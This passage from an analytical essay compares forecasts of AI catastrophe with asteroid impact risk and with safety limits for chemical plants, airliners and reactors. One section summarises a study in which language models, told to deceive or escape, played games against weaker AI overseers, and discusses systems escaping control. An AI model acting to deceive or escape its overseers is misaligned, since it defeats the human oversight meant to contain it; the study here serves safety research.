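| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 27 | 1% |
| January 29 | 1.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
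| February 24 | 0.004% |

A lunar impact took longer to rule out. NASA put the chance at 0.8% on February 19, and by June it had risen to 4.3%. In March 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out an impact using observations that the James Webb Space Telescope had made in February. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the Moon's surface.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

Every measurement of an asteroid's position has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. Analysts calculate where each orbit would put the asteroid on the day of the possible collision. The impact probability is the share of orbits in which the asteroid hits the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

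Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 1.27 million km long and are all equally likely. The Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, sits somewhere on the line, so the chance of impact is 1%. New observations then cut the line in half. The chance doubles to 2% if the Earth is on the half that remains, and drops to zero if it isn't. Each further halving works the same way, so the chance rises to 4% and then 8% as long as the Earth is still on the line.

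In any consistent forecast, the possible new estimates average out to the old one, so a rise from 1% to 2% doesn't mean the next change will also be upward. At 2%, there is still a 98% chance that the estimate will end at zero.

Astronomers expected something like this for 2024 YR4. On January 22, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre, noted that the probability could reach 4–5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". In simulations included in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides from February 4, the estimate would probably fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would pass 20%. The estimate was below 2% at the time, so the chance of it rising to 20% could be no more than about one in ten.

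Observations with large telescopes settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth. A full moon had stopped observations for about a week in February, and the asteroid was very faint by the time they resumed. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurements from the second half of February first lowered the probability of an impact and then ruled it out. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability in one day.

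Borzych reports that radar observations from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have determined the asteroid's orbit within about a week of its discovery as precisely as optical telescopes did in months.

### What a 1% chance set in motion

When the probability reached 1%, astronomers thought the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. Webb telescope observations later narrowed this to about 60 metres. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was only about 20 metres wide, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

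Crossing 1% triggered a series of formal notifications. On January 28, under an internal policy, NASA notified its leadership and other US agencies, including the emergency management agency FEMA, the State Department and the Space Force. The next day, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, alerted the United Nations. Under its rules, the network must warn of any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact, and this was its first such warning outside an exercise. On January 30, the UN's space office passed the warning on to member states.

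The warning also helped astronomers get time on some of the world's best telescopes. Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* describes how observatories gave up discretionary time to study the asteroid.

More expensive steps did not follow. A second international body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, may start planning a mission to deflect an asteroid that is wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met these conditions, but on February 5 the group decided that recommending a mission would be premature. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, and the group could wait for more observations without losing much time. NASA also chose not to publish a map of the places at risk.

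Waiting would have been harder to justify if the asteroid had faded from view before astronomers knew whether it would hit. Telescopes on Earth would not have seen it again until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier images of the asteroid, notes that this would be too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. A later analysis for NASA found that a spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and arrive in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said current technology did not allow such a quick response.

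The most similar earlier case is Apophis, a much bigger asteroid, about 335 metres wide, that astronomers discovered in 2004. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%. That warning ended much faster, because a few days later astronomers found archive images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out the impact.

Astronomers can also check impact probabilities against how often impacts happen, but AI forecasters have no similar check. Farnocchia says asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit Earth about once every 5,000 years on average. If astronomers found every such asteroid in advance, and one in every hundred 1% warnings ended in an impact, these warnings would be about a hundred times as frequent as impacts, or one every 50 years. A 1% warning every year would suggest that the probabilities were too high.

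### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to describe the danger from an asteroid. The Torino scale, which dates from 1999 and is meant for the public, rates the danger from 0 to 10 based on the probability of an impact and the energy it would release. Astronomers later reworded the scale to avoid needless alarm (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*).

| Torino level | Meaning |
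|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with an impact extremely unlikely |
| 2 | A fairly close pass that merits astronomers' attention, with an impact very unlikely |
| 3 | At least a 1% chance of an impact that causes local destruction |
| 4 | At least a 1% chance of an impact that causes regional destruction |
| 5–7 | A credible threat of regional to global devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local to global effects |

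2024 YR4 reached level 3, and Apophis reached level 4 because it was larger. Before 2024, the only other asteroid above level 1 was 2004 VD17, which spent three months at level 2 in 2006. Level 1 is much more common and can apply to very small probabilities. In 2025, an asteroid about a hundred metres wide reached level 1 with a one in 8,300 chance of impact.

The Torino scale is easy to understand but imprecise. In December 2024, the three centres' first impact probabilities for 2024 YR4 differed by less than 20%, yet the European centres rated it 1 and NASA rated it 0. The rating also does not depend on whether the possible impact is 90 days or 90 years away.

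Specialists therefore also use the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, designed for comparing large numbers of possible impacts. It compares an asteroid with the background risk, the chance that any object of the same energy or more will hit the Earth before the date in question:

PS = log10(PI / (fB × DT))

PI is the probability of impact, DT is the number of years until it, and fB is the yearly background rate. For an impact energy of E megatons of TNT,

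fB = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background. A score of 1 means ten times as threatening, and −2 means a hundredth as threatening.

For 2024 YR4 at its peak, the calculation starts with its size. A 60-metre sphere with a typical asteroid density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre has a mass of about 294 million kg. At an impact speed of 17 km per second, its energy would be about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 10.1 megatons. The formula then gives a background rate of about 0.0047 a year, or one impact every 210 years. On February 18, 2025, the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so

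PS = log10(0.031 / (0.0047 × 7.84)) ≈ −0.08

This means that even at its peak, the risk from the asteroid was slightly lower than the background risk. The result is sensitive to the asteroid's size, with a width of 40 metres giving −0.50 and 90 metres giving +0.35.

The score is even more sensitive to the background rate. The formula for that rate fits a 1994 estimate that relied largely on craters on the Moon. If impacts of this size happen once every 5,000 years, the figure in Farnocchia's slides, the score rises to about +1.3, which means the asteroid was about twenty times as threatening as the background. Background rates can therefore be quite uncertain for asteroids too, at least for small ones.

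According to Asteroid Day's *LEARN Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis peaked at a Palermo score of 1.10, which is almost 13 times the background risk. Its impact probability was slightly lower than 2024 YR4's, and its possible impact date was three times as far away, but objects of its size hit the Earth far less often.

The number of years matters because background risk builds up. Chesley and colleagues cite Eros, a very large asteroid with about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. Multiplying that probability by the impact energy gives 160 megatons, about 500 times the figure for 2024 YR4 at its peak. But Eros scores only −3.9, because so many other objects will probably hit the Earth first.

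### Asteroids and AI by 2030

An impact that could cause a global catastrophe needs far more energy than 2024 YR4 had. Chesley and colleagues list three asteroids that are large enough, with energies of 240,000 to 1.9 million megatons. The Palermo formula gives a background rate of 1.5 per million years for impacts at least as powerful as the smallest of the three, and 0.3 per million years for the largest. These rates are consistent with LSU Law's *THE TORINO IMPACT HAZARD SCALE*, which gives the frequency of level 10 events as once every 100,000 years or less often.

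The period from October 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.2 years. Multiplying the background rates by 4.2 gives a chance of 0.0001% to 0.0006%, or between one in 800,000 and one in 160,000. The real risk is probably lower, because the background rates are averages over very long periods, while the risk now comes mainly from asteroids that nobody has found. If surveys had found and ruled out 90% of the large ones, only about a tenth of the background risk from asteroids would remain.

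The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, a natural reference point for extinction, was about 10 km wide. At 20 km per second and the same density as before, an asteroid that size would release about 65 million megatons. The formula gives one such impact every 59 million years, or a chance of about one in 14 million by the end of 2030. The chance of extinction would be lower still, because some people might survive.

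| Event | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Impact large enough for a global catastrophe | 0.0001–0.0006% |
| AI-caused global catastrophe, 2026 experts | 0.3% |
| Impact of a 10-km asteroid | 0.000007% |
| AI-caused extinction, 2022 superforecasters | 0.0001% |

The experts' estimate for AI is roughly 500 to 2,500 times the background risk from asteroids. If the Palermo scale were adapted to compare AI with that background risk, the estimate would score between 2.7 and 3.4, well above Apophis at its peak. Axios reported even higher estimates from AI researchers, of 10% and 20%. Both are more than three times the highest impact probability NASA has recorded for any asteroid of 2024 YR4's size or larger.

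### Is extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid?

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who founded the company AMI Labs, is a well-known sceptic of AI extinction. He is reported to have said that it is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. That would put the risk below one in 14 million, the chance of a 10-km asteroid hitting Earth before 2031.

Even the lowest group forecast for AI, the 2022 superforecasters' one in a million, is above that limit. It covered about eight years. The chance of a 10-km asteroid hitting Earth in that time is about one in seven million, so the AI forecast was about seven times as high. The superforecasters' 0.38% for the period up to 2100 is thousands of times the chance of such an impact over the same period.

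LeCun could be right, because these forecasts may be far too high. But anyone who puts the risk below one in 14 million has to allow for the chance that their argument is wrong. If someone is 99% sure that AI cannot cause extinction before 2031, AI is the smaller risk only if the chance of extinction in the remaining 1% of cases is less than about seven in a million. Their argument would also have to cover systems that companies might build by 2030, not just today's.

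The comparison also depends on the time period. A 10-km asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth within the next billion years unless someone deflects it. Without a time limit, extinction by asteroid could be more likely than extinction by AI, even if AI is by far the greater danger this century.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a more cautious comparison by LeCun, who called any guess a wild one but said that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This allows for a much higher AI risk, since nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers and a war could start in any year. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 1% could agree with LeCun and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. However, if every estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, it is hard to know that the true value is much lower than the risk of nuclear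 war.

### Orbits and judgements

The probabilities for asteroids and AI look similar, but astronomers have much better reasons for theirs. They calculate the probability of a collision from measured positions and the laws of motion, and separate teams can check the result. When NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%, the other two centres estimated 2.8% and 2.3%. By contrast, the 2022 superforecasters and AI experts gave probabilities of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 that differed by a factor of 35.

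Impact probabilities are not exact either. In 2002, Chesley and colleagues warned that they could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error was usually much smaller. Astronomers can study and reduce these errors because they come mostly from imperfect measurements, but better measurement has not yet settled the disagreements about AI.

An asteroid also follows the same path whatever people predict, unless someone sends a spacecraft to deflect it. When NASA ruled out a lunar impact by 2024 YR4, it explained that astronomers had learned more about where the asteroid would be, and that its orbit had not changed. A forecast about AI can change the outcome if it leads companies to slow down or governments to pass laws. It could also increase the danger, for example if a country concludes from it that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for. Someone estimating the risk from AI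 has to predict these reactions as well as the technology.

Another problem is that no one can calculate the background risk from AI. On the Palermo scale, 2024 YR4 was about as threatening as the background risk from space, but AI has no equivalent baseline. The comparison above uses the asteroid rate instead, so it shows that forecasters consider AI much more dangerous than asteroids, but not whether they are right.

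### What the asteroid precedent supports

Governments can act on a probability of around 1%, as they did with the asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA notified other agencies and the warning network alerted the UN even though an impact was unlikely, was almost eight years away, and would have left most of the world safe. Given that precedent, it would be inconsistent to say that 1% is always too small to deserve official attention.

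The experts' 0.3% for AI is below the warning network's 1% threshold, and their 1% for a world of rapid progress is right at it. But the network uses the same threshold for a 10-metre object as for one that could kill a tenth of humanity, and there is a good case for a lower threshold when more is at stake. Chesley and colleagues suggested something similar for the search for possible impacts. Astronomers could set the search limit by probability multiplied by energy, rather than use one fixed probability for every asteroid, and so search for much less likely impacts by larger objects.

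The asteroid precedent offers weaker support for costly measures. When the chance of impact was 1%, and even when it was 3.1%, the space agencies only issued warnings and made more observations, and no one began building a spacecraft. The closest equivalents for AI would be warning governments about dangerous systems and testing those systems more thoroughly. Stopping AI development would be more like launching a deflection mission, and the asteroid case doesn't show what probability would justify that.

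The AI risk is also unlikely to disappear as quickly as an asteroid's. New observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit. By the start of 2002, Chesley and colleagues had counted eight asteroids whose possible impacts called for aggressive observation. Astronomers had ruled out the danger from seven and lost track of the eighth. For AI, answering even the best question from the 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

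If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 really is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the estimate will eventually fall to zero, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. But the asteroid stopped being a threat almost eight years before the possible impact, while a forecast about AI may stay near 1% until shortly before its deadline. The space agencies could wait because they knew the date of the possible impact and knew that better data would arrive within months. Governments don't know when an AI catastrophe might happen, or whether better evidence about the risk will arrive that soon.

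## How large a risk of mass death do safety rules accept elsewhere?

The 1% threshold for asteroids only triggers a warning. Regulators of factories, airliners and nuclear reactors limit the risk itself, to levels much lower than 1%. After Hubinger's post, Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 are far below 10%, so comparing them with other industries' limits takes some arithmetic.

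### Individual risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its limits in 2001. In 2025, it was moving them to its website and did not intend to change the principles behind them.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* starts with limits on individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die from a hazard in a given year. For a member of the public, HSE considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable, and the activity must become safer or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable" and rarely asks for more precautions. Between the two levels, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, but only if the operator assesses the risk properly, reviews it regularly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

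The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year. It is less strict than the limit for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. For comparison, HSE puts a person's risk of dying from any cause at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

Actual risks are usually well below the limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year over the five years to early 1999.

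HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against significant developments where the individual risk is above 1 in 100,000 a year, because leaving a site empty costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer.

### Societal risk

Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people face it. If one plant exposes ten neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and another exposes 10,000 neighbours to the same risk, both meet the limit for the public. But a single accident at the second plant could kill thousands. So regulators also consider societal risk, which is how often accidents kill a given number of people at once.

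HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

HSE allows analysts to extend this limit to other death tolls. The simplest way is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, N:

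maximum frequency = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

An accident that kills 500 people may then happen no more than once in 50,000 years. This rule gives every life equal weight, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A regulator that considers one accident with 500 deaths worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each would need to require that the larger accident be more than ten times as rare. One reason for that view is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments. HSE also gives extra weight to hazards that could harm future generations.

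For 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, the formula gives a limit of once in 80 billion years. That figure is too far from the original case to take literally. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even a burst dam. The criterion also applies to a single site, while an AI forecast covers every system in the world. Britain has about 1,400 major-hazard sites, and if each were at the limit, an accident killing at least 50 people would happen about every three and a half years.

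The 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, or about 1 in 1,500 a year. HSE would not accept that yearly risk of an accident killing 50 people at a chemical plant, and the AI catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many.

However, HSE does not always enforce its societal limit. It estimated that about 50 sites each had a more than 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that could harm 50 or more people. Under the policy in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, inspectors do not force companies to reduce risks that are purely societal. HSE expects companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and they may make larger ones when old plants reach the end of their lives.

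### Airliners and reactors

Aviation regulators require each failure that would probably destroy a large airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

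Someone who flies 50 hours a year on an aircraft with all hundred failures exactly at the limit would face a risk of about 1 in 200,000 a year from them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a much higher US figure, one in 100,000 per hour, but that is an overall fatality rate, not a limit for one type of failure.

Engels and colleagues report that the US limits a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year. Core damage means the fuel overheats and begins to break down or melt. It need not hurt anyone outside, because the reactor's containment building may hold the radioactive material. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a stricter guideline of 1 in a million a year for a large release into the environment. Both figures are per reactor, so a country with a hundred reactors, all exactly at the core damage limit,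 would average one core damage accident per century.

| Event | Highest accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker (UK) | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of a resident in new housing near a chemical plant (UK) | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Accident at one industrial site that kills at least 50 people (UK) | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Core damage at one reactor (US) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
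| Large release from one reactor (US) | 1 in a million a year |
| One type of catastrophic failure on an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

### AI forecasts in the same units

To convert a forecast into an individual risk, multiply the probability of the catastrophe, P, by the share of people who would die in it, d, and divide by the number of years, T:

individual risk per year ≈ P × d / T

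This gives the average person's risk. A global catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity, so using d = 0.1 gives a minimum. The expert panel's estimate of 1%, which assumes rapid AI progress, gives 1% × 0.1 / 4.5, or about 1 in 4,500 a year. That is more than twice the UK limit for the public.

| Forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 | Probability | Minimum individual risk per year | Position on the UK scale |
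|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 expert panel, rapid progress | 1% | 1 in 4,500 | Unacceptable |
| AI models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 1 in 9,100 | Just above the limit |
| 2026 expert panel, no scenario | 0.3% | 1 in 15,000 | Between the two levels |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 1 in 23,000 | Between the two levels |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1 in 56,000 | Between the two levels |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 1 in 800,000 | Almost broadly acceptable |

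All these forecasts are below 1.1%, which many people would call small. But the highest individual risk in the table is almost 180 times the lowest, and only the lowest is close to a level that regulators normally leave alone.

A catastrophe that kills exactly 10% of people reaches the UK risk limit if it has a 0.45% chance of happening in the 4.5 years to the end of 2030. The risk is broadly acceptable only if that chance is below 0.0045%.

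A higher death toll would raise the individual risk. At the experts' 0.3%, the individual risk would reach the UK limit if such a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity on average. Most of the risk may also come late in the period. If four-fifths of the 1% fell in 2030, the individual risk that year would be at least 1 in 1,250, close to the limit for workers in dangerous jobs.

Hubinger's estimate is of the chance that everyone dies, so no assumption about the death toll is needed. A 10% chance over ten years is an individual risk of about 1 in 100 a year. That is a hundred times the UK limit for the public and about equal to HSE's figure for a person's annual risk of dying from any cause.

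### Compton's three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk of destroying the world. In 1942, Edward Teller, another physicist in the US atomic bomb project, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to sustain itself, the whole atmosphere might burn. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Compton, his superior.

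The limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. As Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was "slightly less".

There is good evidence that Compton was worried. Teller recalled in an interview on Web of Stories that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the bomb researchers a separate site.

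The evidence for the number is much weaker. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of Buck's interview with him took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton had not seen the calculations.

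Bethe also denied that the danger had any probability, since he considered ignition impossible. He had been slightly more cautious in testimony to a Senate committee, where he called ignition "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In a report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Teller and two colleagues concluded that burning air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described a later check at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Its physicists assumed a 375-megaton explosion and fusion reactions that happened much more easily than measurements suggested. The reactions still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

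The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's, and call the story apocryphal. The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone in 1945 set a numerical limit on the risk of extinction.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner at MIT, revived the story in 2025 when he urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He estimated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

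Tegmark and three of his students had proposed the term in the paper by Engels and colleagues, which also describes a way to begin estimating the probability. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They then gave each model an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and calculated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much more capable opponent. The calculations included cases where people use trusted AI systems to oversee slightly stronger ones, which then oversee stronger ones still.

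With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a role-playing game about an AI that tries to escape. The debate result is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time.

These figures imply failure rates of 48% to 91%, but they are not yet estimates of the risk from superintelligence. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and in the escape game another language model decided whether the plan had worked. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and their method needs more realistic tests. The physicists who checked whether the atmosphere could burn had a tested theory and measurements of reaction rates, but no one has a tested theory or comparable measurements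 for controlling a superintelligent AI.

The paper also shows why a risk limit set for one event may be too loose for repeated ones. If companies build one new system a year and each has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that none has escaped falls to half after 69 years. If each system's chance of escaping is three in a million, that takes about 231,000 years.

### Proposed limits for AI

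Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI regulation, bases his limit for extinction risk on the one for nuclear meltdowns. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

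His starting point of one in ten million is a thousandth of the US limit on core damage and a tenth of the US guideline for large releases. Starting from the US figures instead would not make his limit for extinction too strict. If a large release from one reactor may happen only once in a million years, it is reasonable to demand that the death of everyone be at least a hundred times rarer.

His conclusion implies a chance of extinction of about 0.1% a year, since that is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Hubinger's estimate is about ten times higher. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate was one in a million by 2030, or about one in eight million a year. Even that would be 12 to 120 times Russell's limit.

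His limit may be difficult to apply because it is so low. His looser figure is close to the rate at which 10-km asteroids hit the Earth. No one could test an AI system often enough to show that its risk is below one in 100 million a year. Regulators would have to rely on safety arguments instead, and these may have hidden flaws, as a safety argument for a particle accelerator did.

NDTV reported that Russell asked governments at a 2026 summit in Delhi to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. As of October 2026, no law or major AI company appears to have set a maximum probability of mass death. The companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but sets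 no limit on the probability of such an incident.

A numerical limit would also need an agreed way to check whether systems meet it. Jackson and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should use the "state of the art", but experts don't agree on what that is. Without a common method, two companies could reach opposite conclusions about whether similar systems meet the limit.

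### Do these limits apply to AI?

The limits in other industries were not written for AI, and HSE treats its own as guidelines. People accept some risks more readily than others, so the same limits do not suit every industry, according to the HSE document that preceded the 2001 one and was republished by the nuclear regulator ONR. Public concern can also matter more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run such activities, even though deaths had been rare.

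Differences in consent and licensing make the comparison worse for AI, since HSE's limits are stricter for people who have less choice. Passengers choose to fly, and a nuclear plant needs permission to operate. But most of the people who could die in a global AI catastrophe have no say in whether companies build more powerful systems, and no authority has weighed the risk on their behalf in the way ministers did for Canvey Island.

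The benefits of AI are a better reason to accept some risk. HSE notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. AI might also save more lives than it takes. If a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, reducing it by 0.7% would offset the 1 in 15,000 risk implied by the experts' forecast. But the benefits would have to arrive by 2030 to offset deaths in the same period, and this calculation treats scattered deaths and the sudden loss of a tenth of humanity as equally bad. HSE's rules also normally count benefits only when a risk is below the upper limit, so benefits could justify the risk if AI progress is slow, but not the 1 in 4,500 risk if it is rapid.

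The most serious objection is that estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than those for engineered systems. HSE itself warns that numerical estimates can mislead people who rely on them alone, and that planning for unrealistic worst cases can cause needless alarm and expense.

When HSE cannot estimate a hazard's probability, it still regulates the hazard, based on credible scenarios. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. HSE requires more precautions the less certain the risk is, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

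The forecasts are also precise enough for some comparisons. The experts' 0.3% would have to be about 67 times too high for the risk to be broadly acceptable. But the forecasts are not precise enough to show whether AI exceeds the UK limit for the public, because that limit falls within a plausible range of error. The individual risk is about 1 in 75,000 a year if the 0.3% is five times too high, and about 1 in 3,000 if it is five times too low.

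## Does a small chance of a very large loss justify costly action?

Safety limits cap the risk that an activity may create. AI has no such limit, but a government can still compare the cost of lowering the risk with the deaths this would prevent. The argument for costly action starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. The action must also lower that probability by enough to justify its cost.

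The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1% chance that a tenth of them die means 8.3 million expected deaths. That 1% is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median for 2030 if AI progress is rapid. The experts' estimate of 0.3% without any assumption about the speed of progress gives 2.5 million expected deaths, and their 0.08% for slow progress gives about 660,000. All three figures are minimums, because a global catastrophe is defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

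The expected loss is not the benefit of acting. A policy that lowers the chance from 1% to 0.9% prevents 830,000 expected deaths, not 8.3 million, and a policy that leaves the chance at 1% prevents none. The benefit is

expected deaths prevented = reduction in probability × deaths in the catastrophe

The case for action depends on how much the action would lower the probability of a catastrophe, and forecasters have published far less about that than about the risk itself.

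### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death when they judge safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US economic output per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this amount comes to 5–10% of income a year.

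Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid the disease. He admits the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount to give up.

The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The main version assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, in a single event ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, another year's GDP half of what remains, and so on. If S is total spending in years of GDP, then

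remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^S

The person is selfish and places no value on future generations. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
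| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other main assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is low enough that the best amount to spend is zero.

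The percentages in this March 2025 draft look too high by its own figures. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per American. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to mix units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption and spending in decades of consumption. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases considered.

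We can test that conclusion without the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions it would lower the chance by only 0.033 points, so to be worthwhile the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. It may well be that effective, though nobody has measured it. Jones assumes that spending a year of US output, almost $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk, and the first few billion dollars of safety work could easily achieve more per dollar.

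The expert panel's forecasts support less spending than Jones's 1%, because they are for an event that may kill only a tenth of humanity. A 1% chance of such an event gives the average person a 0.1% risk of death, and removing that risk completely is worth $10,000 per American. Spending 1% of GDP from October 2026 to the end of 2030 would cost about $3,600 per American, so it would have to remove 36% of the risk to be worth the cost. If the chance is 0.3%, as the experts forecast, removing the whole risk is worth only $3,000, which is less than the cost. Spending 0.1% of GDP would be much easier to defend, because it would need to remove only 3.6% of the risk if the chance is 1%, 12% if it is 0.3%, and 45% if it is 0.08%.

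### If future generations count

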